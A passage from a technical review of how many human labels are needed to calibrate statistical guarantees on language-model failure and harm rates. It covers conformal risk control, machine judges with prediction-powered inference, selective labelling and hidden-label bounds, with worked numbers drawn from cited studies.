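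Basu's comparison of betting bounds with the exact bound gave mixed results, although he writes that betting bounds are provably tighter. With 134 labels and a 20% target, the assistant could answer 41% of requests using betting and 33% using the exact bound. With 549 labels and a 1% target, it could answer 6% using betting and 48.5% using the exact bound. He used a single split of each dataset, and a betting bound depends on the order of the labels, so it can give a tighter result on one sample without being tighter on average.

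### Where a fixed order should start

Since the bound couldn't be improved, Balaji looked at the correction. Fixed-order testing removes the division by 20, but starting from the strictest cut-off made things worse because that cut-off accepts only nine answers. Even if all nine are right, the upper bound on their error rate is 23%, so with any target below that, the procedure fails its first test and stops.

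Basu could start with the strictest cut-off because his loss is 0 for every request the assistant doesn't answer from storage, so all the labels count at each step. When the limit is on error among accepted items, the strictest cut-off has the fewest labels to test it.

Balaji's solution is to start further down the list, where the accepted set should contain several times the zero-failure minimum. He fixes the cut-offs in advance using scores from the training problems. Starting at the minimum did worse than the standard rule when the target equalled the model's error rate, because a single error ended the procedure. For a 10% target, the minimum is 22 accepted answers. Starting at three times that number, 66, allows three errors, whereas the standard rule with 20 sizes would allow none among the same 66.

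When the target was three quarters of the model's error rate, this raised the average share of accepted answers from 5% to 16%, and the share of draws with an approved cut-off from 10% to 28%. The average share of accepted answers was only 7% with the standard rule reduced to five sizes, and 10% with a test of a single well-placed cut-off.

More labels help only if the verifier ranks answers well. Balaji simulated a model with a 16% error rate and a 12% target. When the verifier ranked a right answer above a wrong one 76% of the time, the procedure approved a cut-off in most draws with at least about 200 labels, and accepted half of all answers with at least about 500. When that figure was 66%, 3,000 labels weren't enough to accept half.

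### Separate limits for user groups and types of harm

One group can have a much higher error rate than the others even when the overall rate stays within its limit. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) calibrated one cut-off on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, with a 10% limit on the error among answered questions. They then tested it on a mixture in which half the questions were hard. The error of one model with 4 billion parameters exceeded the limit in 47% of trials with the single cut-off, and in none with a separate cut-off for each difficulty level.

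Each user group needs its own calibration labels. If a developer wants a 5% limit for each of ten groups, all valid together with 95% confidence, dividing δ equally gives each group δ = 0.005. Each group then needs 104 clean labels, or 1,040 in total. Without dividing δ, 59 per group would be enough, but the chance that at least one of the ten guarantees fails could reach 40%. If one group sends 2% of the prompts, getting 104 labels from it takes about 5,200 random prompts, so it is better to sample each group separately. Abstention increases these counts. If the filter accepts 20% of replies in every group, each group needs five times as many labels, or 520.

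Covering several types of harm takes fewer labelled replies than covering several groups of prompts, because raters can judge the same reply for insults, dangerous advice and privacy violations at once. Setting a limit for each of ten types of harm takes 104 labelled replies in total, each judged for all ten types. But if a limit applies only to certain prompts, such as a limit on dangerous advice in replies to medical questions, those prompts form a separate group and need their own labelled replies.

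Basu tried to give each of the eight request types in MASSIVE its own guarantee at a 10% target. Only calendar requests, with 167 labels, got one. The other seven types had 32 to 78 labels each, too few for the Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds he describes. With the exact binomial bound, he could have approved at least their strictest cut-offs, since 22 labels are enough at δ = 0.10 if none shows an error. He also used the full δ for each type, so even if all eight had passed, he would not have had a joint guarantee at that δ.

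Salem and colleagues divide δ among the groups. Their method tries the most specific group's cut-off first and moves to a broader group's if the question is rejected. On the science questions, with about 586 calibration labels, five overlapping groups and δ = 0.05, the 4-billion-parameter model could answer 48% of questions. It could answer 58% without dividing δ, and 85% with one cut-off for everyone. Most of the drop from 85% to 48% came from the fallback, because the broad groups handle only the questions that the specific cut-offs rejected, and those are harder than average.

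They keep any group with at least 30 calibration labels. That is enough for a 10% limit at δ = 0.05, where the minimum is 29, but dividing δ by five raises the minimum to 44. A group with 30 to 43 labels therefore uses up part of δ but cannot get a guarantee.

For a model moved to a new kind of question, they measured how the share it could answer grew with labels from the new dataset. The model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and δ was not divided:

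| New labels | Questions answered |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0% |
| 50 | 28% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 250 | 68% |
| 500 | 70% |

These shares are probably somewhat too favourable. Salem and colleagues try 100 cut-offs and use the loosest that passes, without correcting for the choice, although the error among answered questions can fall and rise again as the cut-off changes. In their tests with a single cut-off for everyone, the error exceeded the 10% limit in 9% to 11% of trials, about twice the promised 5%. They attribute this to a loose bound with a small calibration set, but a loose bound would cause fewer failures. Noise in the test sets explains some of the excess, and the uncorrected choice of cut-off may explain the rest.

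## Can machine judges and selective labelling replace some human labels?

Separate limits for several groups can take a thousand labels or more. A machine judge, usually a language model that rates replies in place of a person, can rate that many replies in minutes. If its scores follow human ratings closely, it can replace more than half of the labels needed for an average loss. For rare, severe failures it usually replaces far fewer, and people still have to label some of the replies it rates as harmless.

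### Ratings and independent examples

Developers can often save ratings without using a machine judge. Suppose a developer takes 200 prompts, generates 10 replies to each, and asks three people to rate every reply. That makes 6,000 ratings, but the n in the guarantee is still 200, because replies to the same prompt tend to be good or bad together. With n = 200, Hoeffding's margin is 0.087. Using n = 6,000 instead would give 0.016, and the resulting bound could fail with probability much higher than δ.

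With m prompts, k replies per prompt and r raters per reply, the variance of the observed average loss is

A/m + B/(mk) + C/(mkr).

A is the variance between prompts, B the variance between replies to the same prompt, and C the variance between ratings of the same reply. Adding raters per reply reduces only the C term, adding replies per prompt reduces the B and C terms, and adding prompts reduces all three. If A is 0.02 and B and C are 0.01 each, the 6,000 ratings give a variance of 0.000107. Collecting only 400 ratings, one for a single reply to each of 400 prompts, gives a slightly lower variance of 0.000100.

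If ratings are the only cost, adding a new prompt is therefore always better than adding a second rater, at least for estimating an average. A second rater can be better when prompts are expensive, for instance because specialists have to write them. Suppose the developer collects one reply per prompt, and each new prompt costs as much as c ratings, not counting the ratings of its reply. For the same budget, two raters per reply then give a lower variance than one if c is greater than 2(A + B)/C, which is six with the numbers above.

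### When raters make mistakes

Ratings that are too harsh and ratings that are too lenient cancel out in an average but not in the tail, because the harsh errors push replies into the worst tenth and the lenient ones push replies out of it. Even balanced errors therefore tend to raise the CVaR.

The problem is worst when real failures are rare. Suppose 1% of replies are severe, and raters miss 10% of these and wrongly mark 2% of the rest as severe. They will mark 2.88% of all replies as severe (0.9% correctly and 1.98% wrongly), nearly three times the true share. In the three-value example, the CVaR at 0.9 would appear to be 0.64 instead of 0.55, and more labels would only bring the estimate closer to 0.64. A chatbot that never fails would pass the zero-failure rule, which requires 59 clean labels in a row, only 30% of the time.

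Extra raters are worth paying for here. If three people rate every reply and the majority decides, the apparent share of severe replies falls to 1.09%, assuming the raters make errors independently. A cheaper option is to have two more people rate only the replies that the first rater marked as severe, and to keep the mark if at least one of them agrees. In a sample of 500, this means about 14 replies and 28 extra ratings, and the apparent share falls to 0.97%.

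That figure is slightly too low because nobody rechecks the failures the first rater overlooked. The developer should also get second opinions on a random sample of the replies that passed, because overlooked failures make a guarantee wrong, while false alarms only make it more cautious than necessary. Second opinions don't help if all the raters misjudge the same ambiguous replies.

### Correcting a machine judge with human labels

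A machine judge makes errors too, and simply treating its scores as human labels carries its bias into the result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proposed a correction in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The developer lets the judge score a large number N of unlabelled replies and takes the average. On the n replies that people have labelled, the developer also computes the average difference between the human loss Y and the judge's score J, and adds it:

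estimate = (average of J over N unlabelled replies) + (average of Y − J over n labelled replies).

Suppose the judge marks 8% of 10,000 unlabelled replies as failures. Among 500 labelled replies, it marks 7% as failures, while people mark 10%. Adding this difference of three percentage points to the judge's 8% gives an estimate of 11%. The human labels alone would have given 10%, but the judge's scores suggest that the labelled sample had slightly fewer failures than usual.

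The estimate is right on average however poor the judge is. Its variance does depend on the judge. Because the two samples are independent, the variances of the two averages add up to

Var(J)/N + Var(Y − J)/n.

A poor judge can make this larger than Var(Y)/n, the variance from human labels alone. The developer can prevent that by giving the judge a weight w:

estimate = (average of Y) + w × (average of J on unlabelled replies − average of J on labelled replies).

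At w = 0 the judge has no influence, and at w = 1 this is the earlier formula. If N is very large, the judge's average on unlabelled replies has almost no sampling error, and the variance becomes

[Var(Y) − 2w·Cov(Y, J) + w²·Var(J)]/n.

The variance is lowest when w = Cov(Y, J)/Var(J). It then equals (1 − ρ²)·Var(Y)/n, where ρ is the correlation between human and machine scores. A judge with a correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variance (1 − 0.64), so 180 labels give the same standard error as 500 without the judge. With only 1,000 unlabelled replies, the developer would need 243 labels to reach that standard error.

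Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this into a planning rule in which the share of labels saved is roughly ρ². They also point out that if both people and the judge give yes/no verdicts, no other asymptotically unbiased estimator can save more labels with the same verdicts. Rater noise also limits the saving. With the variances from the earlier example, it makes up a quarter of the variance of a single rating, so even a judge that predicted the true loss of every reply exactly could save only 75% of the labels.

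Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the method on six datasets of machine translations, estimating how much better one translation system was than another. They used 20 to 200 human-labelled inputs and 800 unlabelled ones. Intervals based only on one language-model judge's scores were very narrow, but they contained the true difference only about 30% of the time instead of 95%. After the correction, the same judge's intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human labels alone.

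These intervals use a normal approximation. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, a test based on it raised false alarms too often when the labelled sample was small, partly because the variance and the weight were estimated from the same few labels. Their alternative, a permutation test, was more reliable, but it requires the score differences to be symmetric around their mean, and a loss that is nearly always 0 and occasionally 1 is highly asymmetric.

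### A guarantee from both kinds of label

Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024) combined the correction with the rule of Bates and colleagues in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* to get a guarantee that holds at any sample size. They offer two versions.

The first version gives each labelled case its own block of N/n unlabelled ones and computes

W = (average judge loss in the block) + (human loss − judge loss on the labelled case).

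The n values of W are independent and their expected value is the true risk, so a betting bound applies. But W can lie between −1 and 2, a range three times as wide as the original loss, so the bets have to be smaller. Even if neither the judge nor the raters find a failure, supporting a 5% limit at δ = 0.05 takes 182 labels, compared with 59 for the exact binomial bound without a judge. The weight w also stays at 1, because choosing it from the calibration labels would break the guarantee.

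The second version is for yes/no losses and uses the fact that

failure rate ≤ (share that the judge marks as failures) + (share of failures that the judge misses).

The developer puts an exact binomial bound on each share, using unlabelled cases for the first and human labels for the second, and divides δ between them. This works well if the judge rarely raises a false alarm, because each false alarm counts as a failure. If a judge catches 80% of failures but wrongly marks 3% of acceptable replies, and the true failure rate is 1%, the right-hand side is 3.97%. No number of labels can bring the bound below that. Without the judge, five failures in 500 human labels give a bound of 2.1%.

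Einbinder and colleagues tested both versions on ImageNet photos, with a target miss rate of 15% and δ = 0.10. As the judge, they used the classifier whose answer lists they were calibrating, which is right about 81% of the time. Its errors could only make a list look better than it was, so the second version had no false alarms to correct for. The second version did best when labels were scarce, but the first overtook it as labels were added. A normal approximation gave shorter lists, but with 130 labels it exceeded the target miss rate in 18% of splits, rather than the allowed 10%. Treating the judge's answers as human labels also exceeded the target.

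In a second test, a language model read film reviews and could stop early once it was confident of its verdict. The risk was the share of early verdicts that were wrong although the model would have been right after reading the whole review. The target was 10% with δ = 0.01. Another 50,000 reviews had only machine labels. With 300 human labels, the second version usually let the model stop earlier than human labels alone did, but the first version never let it stop early, probably because of the smaller bets. The first version needs at least 141 labels for this target, but half of the 300 were used to choose the order in which to test thresholds, and only reviews with an early verdict counted. With 4,000 labels, the first version beat human labels alone and the second no longer did.

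### Why the saving shrinks for rare failures

The saving depends on ρ², which can be small even when people and the judge almost always agree. The next table shows the saving at different failure rates, calculated with the formulas of Chen, Guo and Li, for the judge that catches 80% of failures and wrongly marks 3% of acceptable replies as failures.

| True failure rate | Agreement with people | Share of the judge's marks that are real failures | Labels saved |
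|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.3% | 75% | 56% |
| 1% | 96.8% | 21% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 97.0% | 2.6% | 2% |

As failures become rarer, a machine judge agrees with people more often, but the number of human labels it saves falls almost to zero, because almost all of the agreement comes from replies that are obviously fine. For example, at a failure rate of 1%, a judge that approves every reply agrees with people 99% of the time and saves no human labels.

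Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method can save more than half of the labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Saving more than half for a chatbot that fails in 1% of replies therefore requires a judge that is wrong in fewer than 1% of cases. Otherwise, at least half of the replies it marks as failures are harmless, even if it catches every failure. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found larger savings only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

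For the CVaR, the developer can apply the same correction to the excess over a fixed t, but the number of labels saved then depends on the correlation between the human excess and the machine excess. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports that language-model judges tend to avoid extreme categories. Suppose a judge in the three-value example agrees with people on every reply except the severe ones, which it marks as 0.5 instead of 1. Its scores have a correlation of 0.96 with people's scores, and it saves 93% of the labels for the average loss. With t = 0.5, though, its excess is always 0, so it saves no labels for the CVaR at 0.9. Using its 0.5 marks as a sign that a reply might be severe would save only about 7%.

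Other methods estimate the judge's error rates on a small labelled set and use them to correct its verdicts on a large unlabelled one. Feng, Shen and colleagues build a test with controlled error this way in *Noisy but Valid* (2026). The simplest correction of this kind is

failure rate = (share marked − false-alarm rate)/(catch rate − false-alarm rate).

The judge in the table marks 3.77% of replies when 1% are failures, and the formula returns exactly 1%. But if the developer believes the false-alarm rate is 2.5% instead of 3%, the formula returns 1.6%, and at 3.5% it returns 0.35%. Estimating the false-alarm rate from 500 labelled replies normally gives an error of half a percentage point or more. The catch rate is harder to estimate because those 500 replies contain only about five failures. It may also differ between kinds of reply, so *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*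 (2026) includes a version that lets the judge's error rates vary across groups of outputs.

Certifying a judge's overall error rate doesn't guarantee that it catches rare severe replies either. Lamb and colleagues bound the average error of a safety judge. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) instead lets the judge decline uncertain cases and uses the exact binomial bound to limit the share of wrong verdicts among the rest. That share stayed at or below the target in all reported tests. But if 1% of replies are severe, a judge could miss all of them and still have an error rate of only 1%.

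### Labelling the suspicious replies more often

A judge can also help by choosing which replies people should read. Random samples contain few failures, so the developer can label a larger share of the replies that the judge marks. To keep the estimate unbiased, each label has to count in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ ℓᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the labelled replies,

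where ℓᵢ is the loss of reply i, πᵢ its probability of being labelled, and N the number of replies in the pool.

Suppose a pool of 10,000 replies contains 100 failures. The judge marks 400 replies, including 80 of the failures, which leaves 20 failures among the other 9,600. If people label 250 replies from each group, each label represents 1.6 replies in the marked group and 38.4 in the unmarked group.

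If the labelled replies from the marked group include 50 failures, these contribute 50 × 1.6 = 80. The result depends on the other group:

| Failures found among 250 unmarked replies | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80% |
| 1 | 1.18% |
| 2 | 1.57% |

One missed failure, if found, moves the estimate as much as 24 failures that the judge caught. There is a 59% chance of finding none of the 20 missed failures, and the estimate is then typically too low.

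The standard error still falls by a third, from 0.45 percentage points with 500 random labels to 0.30. About 88% of the remaining variance comes from the unmarked group. The standard error would be lowest if people labelled about 366 unmarked replies and 134 marked ones.

Selective labelling helps a guarantee less than it helps the standard error. With 250 labels each for the marked and unmarked replies, δ = 0.05 divided equally between the two groups, and no failures found among the unmarked replies, exact binomial bounds give a combined upper limit of 2.4% on the failure rate. If one of the labelled unmarked replies is a failure, the limit rises to 3.1%. A random sample of 500 with five failures gives 2.1%. The unmarked group makes up 96% of the pool, and only human labels can show that few failures remain in it.

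*Importance sampling* applies the same weighting to how replies are generated. The developer samples from a modified model that fails more often, then weights each reply by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the modified one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 such samples per request, compared with 10,000 ordinary ones, gave reliable estimates of harm for most of the harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark. Even with this tenfold saving, there are far more replies than people could rate.

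The method can also miss failures altogether. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes how importance sampling over *inputs* often finds no input that triggers the rarest events, and then estimates their probability as zero. The paper also covers splitting a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. For example, a failure with probability one in 10,000 could be the last of four score levels, where one in ten cases reaches the first level and one in ten at each level reaches the next. This requires a score that rises steadily on the way to a real failure, so it would not work for failures that the judge can't recognize.

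### Stopping as soon as the bound is low enough

With many calibration sets, the developer could reach the target with fewer labels than planned by stopping as soon as the bound passes, but every check gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. If the true failure rate is 5%, a developer who checks the exact binomial bound after every label has a 10.6% chance of seeing it pass a 5% limit within the first 153 labels, about twice what δ = 0.05 allows. That chance keeps growing as labelling continues.

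Betting bounds avoid this problem because Ville's inequality covers every check at once. The next table shows how many extra labels that protection requires for a 5% limit. The bets use a stake of 0.84, which suits a true failure rate of 1%.

| Failures so far | Labels needed, sample size fixed in advance | Labels needed, checking after every label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
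| 2 | 124 | 153 |
| 3 | 153 | 193 |

Each row needs about a fifth to a quarter more labels, but the developer no longer has to choose a row before starting. If the true failure rate is 1%, labelling stops after 73 replies in 48% of cases and after about 122 on average. The fixed plan that allows three failures always takes 153 labels and still fails 7% of the time. Allowing unlimited checks also takes surprisingly few more labels than allowing a few. Dividing δ equally between just two planned checks would already raise the clean count at the first one to 72.

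The choice of stake matters more here than in a fixed plan. If the stake is 0.84 and the true failure rate is between about 2.5% and the 5% limit, the gambler's wealth tends to shrink, and labelling may never end even though the system is within its limit. The developer should therefore set a maximum number of labels or let the stake adapt as labels come in.

Sequential checks can be combined with machine judges. Einbinder and colleagues point to a method by Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro that decides case by case whether to collect a human label, uses those labels to correct a machine's predictions, and keeps its guarantee at every step. The method requires a risk that only rises or only falls as the threshold increases. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses human and machine labels to monitor a system after release,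 when human labels arrive slowly and unlabelled cases are plentiful.

### When only some cases ever get a label

The weighted estimate works only if each reply's chance of being labelled is known and above zero. Many existing labels don't meet this condition. A company may have human ratings only for replies that users reported or that a filter sent to reviewers, and the remaining replies may be better or worse in ways that nobody recorded.

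*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows that more data of the same kind can't resolve this. In one example, a quarter of all cases have labels, half of them 0 and half 1. One model always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1, so each is wrong in half of the labelled cases. If every hidden label is 0, the first model is wrong in only 12.5% of all cases and its CVaR at level 0.5 is 0.25, while the second model's is 1. If every hidden label is 1, these values are reversed, but the records look the same.

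A conclusion therefore needs an assumption about the hidden cases. Mansouri uses a number Γ that limits how far the odds of an outcome can differ between hidden and labelled cases that otherwise look alike. If p is the probability of the outcome among labelled cases, its probability among hidden ones lies between

p/(p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp/(1 − p + Γp).

For example, suppose reviewers have labelled 40% of a chatbot's replies, and exactly 1% of these are failures. With Γ = 3, the failure rate among the other 60% can range from 0.34% to 2.94%. The overall rate then lies between 0.6% and 2.2%, and the CVaR at 0.9 of this yes/no loss lies between 0.06 and 0.22. This uncertainty would remain even without sampling error, which would widen the range further.

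In Mansouri's simulations, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cases narrowed the average certified range for the CVaR from 0.614 to 0.147, but the part that came from hidden labels stayed at 0.095 throughout.

He also used loan records, which don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Among accepted applicants, a model trained to emphasize defaults had the lowest CVaR at the 0.95 level (0.661). For all applicants, even with Γ = 1, he estimated its CVaR at 0.813, the highest of the three models he compared. That estimate is itself uncertain because it extends a model of accepted loans to people unlike any accepted borrower.

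Recovering some of the hidden labels helps, but how much depends heavily on which cases are chosen. For a fixed model and loss threshold, Mansouri ranks each hidden case by how uncertain its outcome is under Γ, multiplied by how much the outcome would change the excess loss, and divided by the cost of the label. He tested this on loans with known outcomes by hiding about 55% of the labels. Recovering about 16% of the hidden labels in this order removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity, compared with 16% for random recovery. Choosing the cases with the most uncertain predictions can work badly, because with squared error a prediction of 0.5 has the same loss whatever the outcome.

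The result depends on Γ, which can't be verified from the selected labels. Mansouri hid some loans' labels with Γ = 3, then applied his method as if hidden and labelled loans behaved alike (Γ = 1). It declared a winner in all 120 comparisons between models and was wrong in 16.

A chatbot developer is better off than a lender, because people can still read and rate the replies that nobody reviewed. Rating a random sample of them removes the need for Γ. In the example with 60% of replies unreviewed, 200 random labels with no failures would give an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate among those replies at δ = 0.05, about half the bound under Γ = 3.

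## At what number of labels have results stopped changing in experiments?

Experiments usually show little change beyond 200 to 500 labels when the target is about 10% and the guarantee holds only on average. Results often still change at 1,000 labels under a 95% guarantee or a stricter target. Most published curves show averages over many calibration sets, but a developer has only one set, and its cut-off can be far off even at sizes where the average has stopped changing.

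### How the accepted share levels off

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested a language-model judge that compares two replies to the same question in both orders. The judge gives a verdict only if its preference, averaged over the two orders, is clear enough. A verdict counts as an error if people preferred the other reply.

The experiments used calibration sets of 50 to 1,000 labelled pairs drawn from a pool of 2,000, with 500 random splits at each size, for four judges and three datasets. The target was an average error rate of at most 10% among accepted verdicts. The table shows two of the twelve judge-dataset combinations, with Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters as the judges.

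| Labels | 7B judge, Chatbot Arena: accepted | Error | 14B judge, MT-Bench: accepted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26% | 6.2% | 47% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 32% | 7.7% | 54% | 8.1% |
| 200 | 38% | 9.0% | 53% | 9.0% |
| 500 | 42% | 9.8% | 52% | 9.7% |
| 1,000 | 43% | 10.0% | 51% | 9.8% |

The average error stayed at or below 10% at every size in all twelve combinations. With 50 labels, though, the method usually keeps its error low by accepting fewer verdicts than with 1,000, so the smaller set is not as good. The method takes the loosest cut-off at which the number of errors plus one is at most 10% of the accepted verdicts. If 20 calibration verdicts pass the cut-off, at most one may be wrong (5%), whereas if 400 pass, up to 39 may be wrong (9.75%). The realised error therefore rises towards the 10% target as the calibration set grows.

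The 14B judge accepted slightly fewer verdicts with 1,000 labels than with 100, but its error went up. Its cut-offs probably varied widely across small calibration sets, with some far too loose and others so strict that they accepted nothing. Splits that accept nothing appear to count as zero error in the average, so they can hide error rates above 10% in other splits.

According to the theorem in *SCOPE*, the average error stays below the target for any judge, but the counterexample by Wang and colleagues concerns a rule of exactly this form. The experiments therefore support the method better than the theorem does. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 5% to 20% of the calibration labels at random, the method accepted fewer verdicts and its error stayed below the target. At 20%, it accepted almost none.

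Even if results on one dataset have stopped changing as labels are added, that also doesn't guarantee a similar error on another dataset. With cut-offs calibrated on RewardBench, where the judges make fewer errors, the error on the other two datasets was 15% to 20%.

### The cut-off keeps moving after the average has settled

*Pause and Reflect* (2026) describes a method that combines a language model's chains of reasoning. In a test on school mathematics problems, the method used conformal risk control to keep confident errors at or below 10% on average. The next table gives means and standard deviations over 20 random splits at each size. The fourth column gives the standard error of an observed share of 10%, √(0.1 × 0.9/n).

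| Labels | Average error | Spread of the error (percentage points) | Formula | Spread of the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.4% | 4.0 | 4.2 | 0.085 |
| 100 | 9.4% | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.060 |
| 200 | 10.2% | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.039 |
| 300 | 10.1% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.029 |
| 500 | 10.1% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.017 |

*Pause and Reflect* reports that the cut-off stabilises at about 200 labels, yet the spread of the cut-off more than halves between 200 and 500. The spread of the error closely follows the formula, which never levels off. Doubling the calibration set reduces the spread of the error by 29% at any size. Whether 200 labels are enough depends on how much an error rate of 12% or 13% in the one deployed system would matter.

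*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) estimates the same effect more reliably, using 2,000 random splits per calibration-set size. It tested a language model with 8 billion parameters that could decline to answer problems, with a target average wrong-answer rate of 6.5%. On one dataset, increasing the number of calibration examples from 50 to 500 lowered the standard deviation of the realised rate from 2.6 to 1.2 percentage points. The spread fell between the smallest and largest size in 71 of the study's 72 configurations. In a separate review of 5,000 splits, the model exceeded both of its main wrong-answer targets in 37% of them, which is possible because the guarantee covers only the average rate.

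### Redraws from a small pool look too much alike

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, let a cheap language model answer multiple-choice questions and pass the unclear ones to an expensive model. Calibration determines how clear the cheap model's preference has to be. In the strictest setting, accuracy may fall at most five percentage points below the expensive model's, on average. They tried three calibration sizes, with 30 random splits each:

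| Labels | Accuracy | Questions passed on | Spread of the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 80.1% | 78.3% | 0.059 |
| 400 | 80.6% | 78.9% | 0.040 |
| 500 | 80.6% | 80.1% | 0.028 |

Judged by accuracy and cost, 300 labels are enough, and Overman and Bayati conclude that a few hundred suffice. But the spread of the cut-off halves between 300 and 500 labels. With independent calibration sets, it would shrink only roughly as 1/√n, from 0.059 to about 0.046.

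The likely reason is that every calibration set came from the same 684 questions. Two random sets of 500 share about 365 questions on average and can never share fewer than 316, so their cut-offs resemble each other more than those from two separate rounds of labelling would. For an average, drawing n examples from a pool of N without replacement multiplies the spread by

√(1 − n/N).

If the cut-off behaves the same way, its spread should fall from 0.059 to 0.032, close to the measured 0.028. Dividing the measured spreads by this factor gives an estimated spread on fresh questions of about 0.079 with 300 labels and 0.054 with 500.

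Measured risk has the opposite problem, because the test set adds sampling error. Using 500 questions for calibration left only 184 for testing, and the spread of the accuracy in this experiment rose from 2.2 to 2.9 percentage points. When a pool is split in half, calibration and testing contribute about equally to the variance, so the measured risk varies about 1.4 times as much as the long-run risk that users would face.

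Splitting a small pool of annotated examples more times can't make up for its size. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) tests filters for factual claims by splitting 60 annotated examples into halves 100 times, and it states that these runs are not independent. With 30 calibration examples and a 95% target, the cut-off depends on one extreme example.

### Curves under a 95% guarantee

The accepted share takes longer to level off when each calibration set has to support its own guarantee. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, measured this for a classifier of small photos that accepts its own answer only if a reliability score allows it. He compared five scores, each with 21 cut-offs and three calibration sizes, and divided δ = 0.05 among all 315 combinations. Entropy measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. Distance measures how far a photo lies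 from typical photos of the predicted class. The table gives the share of test photos accepted:

| Score and error target | 250 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, 5% | 71% | 81% | 85% |
| Entropy and two other scores combined, 5% | none | 68% | 81% |
| Distance, 5% | none | none | 62% |
| Entropy, 10% | 89% | 94% | 94% |

At the 5% target, the entropy curve was still rising at 1,000 labels. The error among the accepted 85% was only 2.05%, and a looser cut-off that accepted 90% would have raised it to 3.1%, still below the target.

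The curve at 10% is flat from 500 labels, partly because the grid of cut-offs is coarse. Neighbouring cut-offs differ by about five percentage points in the share of photos they accept, and the only cut-off looser than the chosen one accepts almost every photo. A finer grid might have shown gains beyond 500 labels.

The 71% at 250 labels was probably lucky. With δ divided by 315, a 5% limit requires at least 171 accepted photos with no errors, or 68% of the 250. On the test photos, accepting 68% by entropy gave an error rate of about 0.6%, so only about a third of fresh calibration sets would have no errors among their first 171 accepted photos. Almost all the others would certify nothing. Gogulapati couldn't observe this variation because he trained one classifier and drew one calibration sample of 1,000 photos, the first quarter of which are his 250.

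Far fewer labels can be enough for a loose target when the developer doesn't have to divide δ. *CARE* (2026) limits omissions in medical summaries to 15% with 95% confidence by testing cut-offs in a fixed order. It tried calibration sets of 15 to 100 documents, with 20 random subsets per size. With 25 or more documents, every subset was enough to certify a setting, and adding documents mainly improved efficiency. Fifteen documents could not have been enough, because the zero-failure minimum for this target is 19.

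### Some curves would look the same for any system

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) calibrates a detector of citations that don't support the claim they are attached to. The target is to catch 90% of these citations on average. The study compared conformal calibration with a plain quantile, which lacks the correction for small samples, with 1,000 splits for each number of labels. The difference between the two methods had almost disappeared by 200 labels.

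These numbers can be calculated without any data. If no scores tie, a cut-off that catches r of n calibration examples catches a share r/(n + 1) of future ones on average.

| Labels | Conformal: measured | Calculated | Plain quantile: measured | Calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.2% | 24/26 = 92.3% | 84.8% | 22/26 = 84.6% |
| 50 | 90.0% | 46/51 = 90.2% | 88.1% | 45/51 = 88.2% |
| 100 | 90.1% | 91/101 = 90.1% | 89.2% | 90/101 = 89.1% |
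| 200 | 90.1% | 181/201 = 90.0% | 89.6% | 180/201 = 89.6% |

A detector that assigned scores at random would produce the same curve. The experiment confirms that the correction matters with 25 labels, but it can't show how many labels this task needs. Finding that out would require recording how many sound citations the detector flags by mistake with each number of labels. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) recommends 1,000 labelled cells for a 90% target, based on the beta distribution of the coverage, which also doesn't depend on the data.

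### Little evidence on human-rated harm

No published experiments seem to vary the number of human harm ratings used for calibration under a CVaR limit. Shi and colleagues varied the calibration size under such a limit, but their losses were missed labels, such as objects in photos. Studies closer to harm or factuality usually test a single calibration size, or limit the average loss instead of CVaR.

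PKU-SafeRLHF is a collection of prompts with pairs of replies labelled for safety. Overman and Bayati used 500 of its prompts for calibration throughout, and Badshah and colleagues used 1,000. Badshah and colleagues' 7B judge accepted 14% of pairs, and its error rate on these averaged 9.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points across splits. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, close to half of the splits exceeded the 10% target. Some of that spread arises because each test set contained only about 140 accepted pairs, but calibration alone would probably produce a standard deviation of about three points.

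For factual errors, the human-labelled sets are often very small. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), by Mohri and Hashimoto, removes doubtful claims from a model's answer until the rest is likely to be correct. Over 1,000 random half-splits, average factuality was close to the target, but factuality varied between splits with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, roughly as expected with 25 examples in each half and a 90% target. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reused human-annotated data from that study, which it describes as 50 claims, to calibrate a filter for another model's answers, and found that the guarantee was not robust to the difference between the two kinds of claim.

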